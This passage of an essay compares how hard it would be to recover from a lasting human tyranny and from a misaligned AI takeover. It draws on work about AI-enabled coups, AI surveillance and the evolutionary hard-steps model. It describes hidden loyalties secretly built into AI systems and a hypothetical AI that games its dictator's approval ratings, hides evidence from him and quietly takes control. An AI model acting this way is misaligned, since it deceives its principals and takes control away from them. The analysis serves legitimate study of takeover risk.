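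North Korea fits this argument poorly because it has fallen far behind its rivals and survived anyway, with help from China and later nuclear weapons. The dilemma may be less severe for a small state that only wants to be left alone than for one that hopes to compete with great powers.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He quotes the figure in a later Econlib post (2008) and admits that it involves guesswork. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5% per century. He also worries that fear of other disasters could lead countries to unite under one government and so bring about a worse disaster. The prospect of an AI disaster did not frighten him, although AI may turn out to be the technology that best solves the problem of succession.

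*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a figure similar to Caplan's. It describes two large obstacles for a regime, which would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and political change. It puts the chance of this over roughly the next century at below 1%. The estimate multiplies rough guesses, including a 5% chance that a dictator would succeed if the technology existed and he tried. It offers Caplan only limited support, because 80,000 Hours knew his figure and cites it.

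Both estimates combine the chance that such a regime appears with the chance that it lasts. If there is a 10% chance that a world totalitarian government will appear in the next thousand years, Caplan's 5% implies that half of such governments would last a millennium. If that chance is 50%, only one in ten would. We therefore can't use his figure to judge whether a human tyranny would be easier to recover from than an AI takeover.

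### Which weaknesses would AI remove?

Dictatorships have had at least six weaknesses, and AI would affect some of them much more than others.

| Weakness | Example | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Germany, 1945 | Only for a ruler who dominates the world |
| Death of the leader | Soviet Union, 1953 | Largely, if AI carries out his wishes afterwards |
| Splits among the elite | Coups in many countries | Partly |
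| Soldiers who refuse orders | Moscow, 1991 | Yes, once machines can replace them |
| Poor information | Romania, 1989 | Partly |
| Economic decline | Soviet Union in the 1980s | Partly |

A ruler whose AI was only as good as his neighbours' could still be defeated by them. But if one state got far enough ahead in AI, it might defeat or intimidate all the others and so end the danger from abroad. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might not even need to fight, since rivals could give in to a threat.

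A dictator's natural death rarely ends a regime at once, as Djuve and colleagues' dataset shows, but it lets someone with different views take over. Medicine might keep a dictator alive much longer. He could also leave an AI in charge of the army and police with instructions to preserve his policies, if his goals could be stored as reliably as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests. The Soviet reforms of the 1950s would have been much harder if the guards had still been following Stalin's orders.

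**Splits among the elite.** No dictator can personally arrest everyone who opposes him. He needs generals, ministers and police chiefs, and any of them might prefer a different ruler. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the need for many people's cooperation also protects democracies. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people, or even one, could seize power. They describe three ways this could happen:

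- A head of state openly builds AI systems, such as military robots, that are loyal to him rather than to the law.
- Somebody at an AI company secretly gives its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems then pass on to the later models they help to build.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Hidden loyalties would threaten a dictator too. If his whole army runs on one company's software, the engineer who wrote it could overthrow him more easily than any general could. AI would therefore reduce the number of people who could betray him while making each betrayal more dangerous.

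Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the best ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production among democratic countries. These measures would work best before a takeover. Afterwards, a dictator could use the same inspections to make sure his own AI systems were loyal to him.

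**Soldiers who refuse orders.** In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government found other commanders and later imprisoned him. But a regime can fall quickly when many soldiers refuse. In late 2024, Syrian rebels took the capital less than two weeks into their offensive because much of the army would not fight for Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled for more than fifty years.

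The governor of the imaginary island recruits most of his constables locally. When he orders them to fire on a crowd, some see their cousins in it and fire over people's heads. Then the neighbouring power sends him machines that can patrol, identify faces and shoot. The machines will fire no matter whose relatives are in the crowd, and he no longer needs to pay the constables or worry about what they think.

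Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses Japan's samurai as an example of fighters who lost their importance. They were superb swordsmen, but they could not defeat conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and they soon lost their privileged position. A state has less reason to satisfy soldiers it can replace. Japan still needed human soldiers after it replaced the samurai with conscripts, but a ruler with a robot army would not.

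People who fear a dictator hide their opinions from him, so he may not know how many of them want him gone. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally to show how much support he had. The crowd began to boo him, and four days later a firing squad shot him.

Surveillance can help a ruler detect and discourage protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, compares records of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest. Because troubled places are the most likely to buy the technology, it is hard to tell whether it reduces later protests. The paper addresses this by using the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

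This is good evidence that AI can suppress local protests, even when people still do the policing. It does not show that the technology would save a regime from a coup or a national crisis. People might also learn what the cameras detect, and an AI trained on censored news and false reports could repeat their errors. An AI whose makers rewarded it for pleasing the dictator might also tell him what he wants to hear, as frightened officials do.

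**Economic decline.** Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low or growth was slow. A crisis leaves people angrier and the government with less money to pay its supporters. AI could reduce this danger to the ruler by producing wealth, and it could also make the ruler less dependent on how well people live.

Carvalho explores an extreme version, which he presents as possible rather than likely. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the powerful no longer need workers or soldiers, so they have little reason to keep public education and other twentieth-century reforms. People might also stop learning difficult skills because they could not compete with AI, so total output could fall. A dictator could survive that decline as long as his own machines kept running, since hungry people would have no labour to withhold and no sympathetic soldiers to join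 them.

AI would have to remove nearly all these risks to make a tyranny last for millennia. A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average. Cutting the risk by 90% would extend the average to 200 years, about as long as many ancient empires lasted, and cutting it by 99% would extend it to 2,000.

### Would people evolve to resist?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could be permanent. In a forum discussion, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that people would keep evolving, and any trait that helped them have more children under the regime would spread. Over thousands of generations, they might become better at evading or undermining their rulers. A ruling family would also change, because children inherit a random mixture of their parents' genes and often differ from the founder.

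Humans would take a very long time to evolve a greater ability to escape control. If 1% of people carried a gene that made them better at escaping, and carriers had 1% more surviving children on average, the gene would need about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to reach half the population. Selection might also favour submission. Resistance to poison helps rats survive, but people who resist a police state are more likely to be imprisoned or killed. If they have fewer children than obedient people, evolution could make the regime more secure.

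Other participants in the discussion suggested that a government could control evolution directly. It could design people to be docile, as MacAskill also suggested, or sterilise everyone and decide who may have children. One participant compared society to the body, where cells have largely cooperated for hundreds of millions of years even though some become cancerous. But cancer causes about one in six human deaths, so the comparison also suggests that a ruler's control can fail. It does not suggest that rebels would benefit, because a tumour that kills the body dies with it.

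Miller also poses a dilemma for an AI that rules people. If its values and priorities never change, people will eventually find weaknesses that it cannot correct, like gazelles that learn to escape a cheetah that never adapts. If it can change itself enough to keep up, its goals may change too, and then its rule is not really permanent. But a system can improve its methods without changing its aim, as a chess program does when it learns new openings. Miller is right that stable goals are harder to guarantee when a system can redesign itself, though a change of goals might not benefit the people it rules.

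Miller is more persuasive when he asks why a ruler with excellent machines would keep oppressing people, since guarding them takes resources and their work is worth nothing. A participant mentioned factory farming as a kind of permanent tyranny that humans impose on animals. Miller replied that people would probably stop keeping the animals once they could grow the same meat without them. He concludes that a ruler who wanted only labour would replace humans, so the danger would be extinction. This argument applies better to an AI that wants resources than to a human who wants admirers or believes that everyone must follow his religion.

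One participant remarked that most historians and political scientists would find the idea of permanent tyranny "really out there". The historical record supports their skepticism about regimes that depended on human soldiers and officials, but it is much weaker evidence about regimes that might not need them.

### The tyrant's own alignment problem

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI has to trust the AI. He may be unable to read its code, and if it plans better than he does, he may not notice that it is deceiving him. Carvalho asks who would control the people who control AI, but a tyrant who relied on AI might not control it.

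Suppose a dictator asks his AI to keep him in power, and it learns instead to keep his approval ratings high. While he is popular, he cannot tell the difference. When his popularity falls, the AI hides the evidence from him, and later it decides whom he meets and which reports he reads. He still signs the orders, but the AI chooses them, so control has passed from a human tyrant to a misaligned AI without a coup.

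The dictator could reduce this risk by buying AI systems from several makers and using each to check the others. He could also keep people in important positions, but then he would have to worry about their loyalty again. Human rulers have always faced a version of this problem, but a disloyal general usually needs other people to follow him, while an AI that already runs the army, the police and the power stations might not.

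This problem makes a lasting human tyranny less likely, but it gives the subjects little hope, because a dictator can lose control of his AI without power returning to them.

### What would still be different about a human ruler?

A human ruler would almost certainly want some humans to stay alive, if only himself, his family and his friends, so extinction is much less likely than under an AI that does not care about people. But he might not need many others. Carvalho imagines a wealthy elite that withdraws into isolated palaces and sees no reason for the rest of humanity to exist. The survivors' descendants might one day govern themselves, but that would not help the billions who had died.

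A human ruler can also change his mind. He may feel pity, grow tired of ruling or come to doubt his beliefs, and people who share his language and culture know something about how to persuade him. An AI might also come to care about people, but we have much less reason to expect it. But the human rulers most determined to make their system permanent may be the least open to persuasion. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that fanaticism, which includes complete moral certainty, was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. An earlier version of the profile by 80,000 Hours also warned that new technology could help a totalitarian regime exclude any official who wasn't a "true believer".

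Even a ruler who has lost his enthusiasm for power may be afraid to give it up. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of dictators whose power was largely personal were exiled, were imprisoned or died immediately after losing office. Those who gave way to a democracy fared better than those who gave way to another dictator. People who want to end a tyranny can therefore sometimes offer the tyrant a safe retirement. It is hard to know what comparable offer would satisfy an AI that wanted as many resources as possible.

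Heirs may be the greatest source of hope for ending a tyranny. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and continue his system. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped dismantle it, and Spain held free elections in 1977. In Taiwan, Chiang Ching-kuo inherited his father's dictatorship and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. Heirs often preserve the dictatorship instead, as the Kims have in North Korea, but each succession provides another chance for reform. If each heir had a one-in-ten chance of being a reformer, there would be a 65% chance of at least one reformer over ten successions.

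A dictator could eliminate those chances by living indefinitely or by leaving an AI to enforce his wishes. In the second case, people might still be obeying him a thousand years after his death, and his compassion, his doubts and his children's opinions would no longer make any difference.

### When a human has the AI's advantages

An ordinary dictator fails to meet several of the conditions needed to prevent recovery permanently, but a dictator who used AI to rule the whole world could meet most of them.

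| Condition | Ordinary dictator | World dictator with AI | Misaligned AI in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | Usually for years or decades | Possibly for ever, if AI enforces his wishes | Possibly for ever, if it can maintain itself |
| Wants to prevent recovery | Yes | Yes, unless he or an heir changes his mind | Probably, while people could build a rival |
| Can detect and defeat revolts | Often | Almost always | Almost always |
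| Faces no outside help for the people | No | Yes | Yes, unless a rival AI helps |
| Becomes steadily harder to remove | Rarely | Possibly | Possibly |

In one respect, a human dictator fits the argument better than an AI does. A dictator wants people to obey him, whereas a misaligned AI might not care how people govern themselves once they were no threat to it. He might interfere with religion, marriage and schools, which would not interest an AI whose only goal was to build more computers.

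A ruler's ability to prevent recovery would therefore come from having AI and no rivals, whether or not a human gave the orders. A king with robot soldiers and no foreign enemies would be harder to overthrow than an AI that still needed people to run its power stations. Whether the ruler was human or an AI would affect how likely it was to spare people or give up power voluntarily, but would matter much less to whether people could overthrow it.

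A misaligned AI has one advantage over a human dictator in staying in power, because it does not need to make a powerful AI loyal to a human. If nobody solves that problem, a dictator who relies on AI may lose control to it, resulting in an AI takeover. If somebody does solve it, AI companies can build systems that do what people intend, which makes an AI takeover less likely. But a dictator could use the same solution to make his AI systems obey him.

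## Could intelligent life return after human extinction?

A dictator would almost certainly keep some humans alive, but a misaligned AI might not. If everyone died, chimpanzees, crows and rats might survive, and the descendants of one such species might eventually build a civilisation. Unlike a plague that killed only humans, an AI that stayed in place might stop them.

### How long will the Earth support animals?

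The Sun slowly brightens as it ages, which warms the Earth. Silicate rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, and this removes carbon dioxide from the air more quickly. The removal offsets some of the warming, but plants need carbon dioxide to grow. Plant life could therefore end because the air contains too little carbon dioxide or, if weathering responds only weakly to temperature, because the planet gets too hot.

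Estimates of the time left have grown considerably. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield put it at 100 million years. Most later studies gave between 500 million and 1.5 billion. Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised it to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, partly because recent data suggested that weathering depends only weakly on temperature. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less under a brighter Sun than the simpler models in earlier studies. They calculated the time left in two extreme cases:

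| Carbon dioxide | What ends plant life | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Falls enough to keep the temperature constant | Less than 10 parts per million, the usual limit for plants such as maize | 1.35 billion years |
| Falls enough to keep the temperature constant | Less than 1 part per million, a possible limit for some hardier plants | 1.84 billion years |
| Stays constant | Above 50 °C, too hot for most land plants | 1.68 billion years |
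| Stays constant | Above 65 °C, too hot for all land plants | 1.87 billion years |

Large animals would probably die out sooner. Mammals could hardly live on a planet with an average temperature of 50 °C, and they also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. Animals with large brains need far more than 1%, so a billion years is a generous estimate of the time they have. But it is fifteen times the 66 million years since an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs and left small mammals to evolve into whales, bats and people.

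### What would have to evolve again?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five steps that researchers most often consider improbable: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. If humans alone died out, only the last step would have to happen again. A catastrophe that killed more of the biosphere would undo more of these steps.

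| Most advanced survivors | What would have to evolve | Time it took before |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Language and advanced technology | 6 to 7 million years |
| Small mammals | Large brains, then language and technology | 66 million years |
| Single complex cells | Animals, then everything above | About 1.8 billion years |
| Bacteria | Complex cells, then everything above | About 3.8 billion years |

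If only bacteria survived, evolution would have to go about twice as fast as before to produce another technological species while land plants still existed. It might, since the air already contains the oxygen that animals need. But the times in the table come from the one lineage that succeeded, so they could be much shorter than the average.

A new intelligent species would also not industrialize immediately. *Homo sapiens* lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The new species might at least have more fuel than human survivors would, because new coal and oil could form in the tens of millions of years before it appeared.

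### Carter's argument from our late arrival

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans were an extremely unlikely product of evolution. They appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, nearly halfway through the Sun's life of about 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated processes, so we would not expect them to take similar amounts of time.

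Carter asked how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours. If it usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long, that would be a coincidence. If it usually took far longer, perhaps trillions of years, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would have to do it before their stars burned out. Anyone asking the question would live on one of those planets, and would probably find that evolution had used up much of the available time. This is a form of survivorship bias, as with the historians whose world had survived ten disasters.

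Carter's model requires a number of *hard steps*, n, each of which would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, L. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly proportional to

tⁿ

With four hard steps, the chance of finishing in the first half of the planet's lifetime is only a sixteenth of the chance of finishing at all. On planets where evolution does finish, the average time left afterwards is

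L/(n + 1)

If the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain habitable for another billion, the formula gives about four hard steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, argued for slightly more. But if 1.8 billion years remain, as the newer climate models suggest, the formula gives only about two. It is a very rough guide because we can apply it to only one planet.

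Carter's argument could be right and still tell us little about re-evolution. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, human extinction would undo neither. The important question is how long animals like those alive today would take, on average, to produce another technological species. If the chance is the same every year, then:

| Average wait | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within a billion years |
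|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 10% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.05% | 0.1% |

### What can the dates tell us?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate these waits from the fossil record. They considered the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and assumed that each transition had a constant chance of happening once the previous one had occurred. Before looking at the dates, they treated every power of ten as equally likely for the average wait, so 1 to 10 billion years was no more probable than 1 to 10 trillion. They then used Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities, taking into account that nobody would be here to study the dates unless all four transitions had happened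 in time.

The dates are good evidence against very short waits but almost no evidence against very long ones. If complex cells took two billion years to appear, the average wait for them is unlikely to be a million years, but it could be 10 billion or 10 trillion. The update lowered the probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of evolving during the Earth's lifetime from 18% to 0.03%.

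That figure covers the whole history of life, so it greatly understates the chance of re-evolution from surviving animals. Another version of the model, closer to our question, assumes that vertebrates could not colonise the land until oxygen levels rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. On those assumptions, both transitions happened fairly quickly once they became possible. Even so, the model still assigned more than 60% probability to waits so long that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

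This result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The researchers allowed average waits of up to 10 billion billion years, and the dates could not rule out the longest ones. They defend this wide range by noting how little is known about the transitions. For example, some linguists think human language arose suddenly, and it might have required a rare combination of genetic changes that were useless separately. Others think natural selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye. If language did evolve gradually, other social animals might be able to follow the same path.

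Philosophers also disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should favour theories on which more observers exist. If one possible universe contains 10 civilisations and another contains 10 billion, our existence multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by a billion. Accepting this assumption would largely reverse the result, because it favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that it would also make us practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, without any astronomical evidence.

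Human intelligence may not have been an easy step, even though our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only 6 or 7 million years ago. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo a transition. They found that unlikely steps could then happen quickly or in clusters on the planets that succeed, because a disaster is likely to wipe out slow progress before it is complete.

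### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues think Carter too quickly dismissed the possibility that humans appeared late because the Earth was slow to become habitable for them. Humans could not have lived on the early Earth, which had almost no oxygen in its air. If the planet took four billion years to become suitable for animals like us, our late arrival does not show that we were improbable, because we might have appeared soon after we could. Conditions are already suitable today, so on this view another intelligent species might take much less time to evolve.

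They also question whether an event that happened only once must have been unlikely. There are at least two other possibilities.

**Lost evidence.** Complex cells acquired the ancestors of their chloroplasts, which capture sunlight, more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago, though biologists had long thought such an event happened only once. Only three species with these structures are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

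The first species to acquire an ability may prevent others from acquiring it. Humans might have done this by dominating the environments where another intelligent species could have developed. Researchers still debate whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If humans have been holding other species back, our extinction would make it easier for one of them to take our place.

Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already argued that any alternative must explain why several different transitions each took so long. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* adds that the hard-steps model most simply explains why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. But astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy. Civilisations might also be common but short-lived,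 which would be a bad sign for any species that succeeded us.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Evolution has often produced similar abilities in unrelated animals, which biologists call *convergence*. Eyes that form images evolved about 40 separate times, so they are unlikely to have depended on a single lucky event. If technological intelligence also tended to evolve repeatedly, the loss of one intelligent species might make little difference in the long run.

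Many components of intelligence have evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although their last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm. Wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze. Elephants, dolphins and apes evolved large brains separately. A comparative study that Mills and colleagues cite found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

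But no other living species combines these abilities well enough to build a civilisation. Dolphins have no hands and cannot light fires underwater. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they cannot pass on much of what they learn. Australia had no land connection to other continents for more than 30 million years before people arrived, and none of its animals learned to control fire. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that of perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one developed high intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there might be many routes to intelligence, so it could be likely overall even if each route was very unlikely.

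The evidence makes it plausible that clever animals would outlive us, but it is much less certain that any would develop advanced technology. A second technological species in the fossil record would be far stronger evidence that this could happen, but it might be hard to recognise because little of an industrial civilisation would remain after many millions of years.

### How an AI could prevent a successor

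If a plague killed every human but spared other species, evolution could continue. An AI that killed every human might also use up the planet. If its industry boiled the oceans, it could wipe out all the animals as a side effect.

Even if the AI left the animals alone at first, the rival-AI argument would apply to any intelligent species that evolved from them. About three million years passed between the first known stone tools and the first computers. If a new species developed at a similar pace, an AI that inspected the Earth once every thousand years would have about 3,000 chances to notice and stop it before it built computers.

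Whether intelligent life returned would depend partly on how long the AI lasted and what it had done to the planet. If the AI broke down after ten million years and apes had survived, intelligent life would still have most of a billion years to evolve again. If only bacteria had survived, that might not be enough time.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that another technological species would have a 30% chance of evolving after human extinction. A plague that killed everyone would leave a 70% chance that the Earth never had another civilisation of living things. An AI that also reduced the chance of re-evolution to zero would raise this to 100%, making the permanent loss about 1.4 times as likely as after the plague. If the chance of re-evolution were 90%, the loss would be ten times as likely after the AI, and if that chance were 1%, there would be almost no difference. How much it matters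 that an AI could prevent successors therefore depends on the chance of re-evolution, which Carter's followers and critics dispute.

Other catastrophes could also prevent intelligent life from returning. Mirror bacteria might infect many kinds of animals, and extreme warming could kill most of them. MacAskill (2025) warns in a footnote to *Better Futures* that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. In this respect, AI takeover therefore differs most from a disease that infects only humans.

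### Who would occupy the cosmos?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in that collection, MacAskill says he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. On these estimates, human extinction would affect who lived there more than whether anyone did.

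If we use 50% for both figures, the chance that somebody replaces us is

50% + (50% × 50%) = 75%

If the replacements were also as good as a human civilisation, on average, preventing human extinction would do only a quarter as much good in the long run as it would if nobody could replace us. MacAskill uses this 75% reduction as an example, and still concludes that preventing extinction would be worthwhile.

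His figures are personal judgements, and his chance of re-evolution is far higher than a strong believer in hard steps would accept, at least if human intelligence was one of those steps. The chances of replacement by aliens and by a new species on Earth are also connected. If intelligence very rarely evolves from animals, we should expect fewer of both. But if the origin of life was the only hard step, aliens could be extremely rare even if rats or crows had a good chance of replacing us.

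MacAskill expects a civilisation of AIs to follow an AI takeover, and it would plausibly keep aliens out. Our part of the cosmos would still be occupied, perhaps sooner than if we had to wait for another species. He argues that to call this bad in the long run, we have to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than one under human control, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

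MacAskill suspects most readers will make that judgement. But he sees no strong reason to think we can compare human and AI civilisations while refusing to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A takeover that killed people would also be terrible for its victims, whatever happened a million years later.

### Would a successor count as recovery?

Suppose the epidemic on the imaginary island had killed everyone, including the families in the mountains, and fishermen from a distant country had settled there a century later. The island might have farms and schools again, but the original islanders would not have recovered. Similarly, someone who cares about particular people, or about humanity's languages, arts and unfinished projects, can say that humanity would not have recovered if the descendants of crows built a civilisation.

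Others care mainly that intelligent beings live good lives, whatever their species. Definitions of existential catastrophe reflect this difference. Bostrom's would include a new intelligent species that evolved on Earth, while Ord's would include one only if we understand "humanity" very broadly. On Bostrom's definition, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if another species did well enough in our place.

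Nobody knows what a new intelligent species would value, and it might be kinder than humans or much crueller. With no evidence either way, one could assume that its civilisation would be about as good as ours on average. Someone who thinks human values are unusual and easily lost would expect it to be worse. In the invented example, if a new civilisation were only half as valuable as a human one, a 30% chance of re-evolution would preserve 15% of the expected value that humanity would have had.

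An AI might be a successor to humanity. It would have originated on Earth and might have learned from human writing, so in some ways it could resemble us more than an intelligent octopus would. Greaves's point about AIs that create beings with very good lives applies here. People who would welcome a new species because it was intelligent need another reason to reject an AI. They might say that animals can suffer and care for their young, while an AI might feel nothing and want only to make more computer chips. Their opponents can reply that we don't know whether future AIs will be conscious, and that evolution doesn't guarantee good values either.
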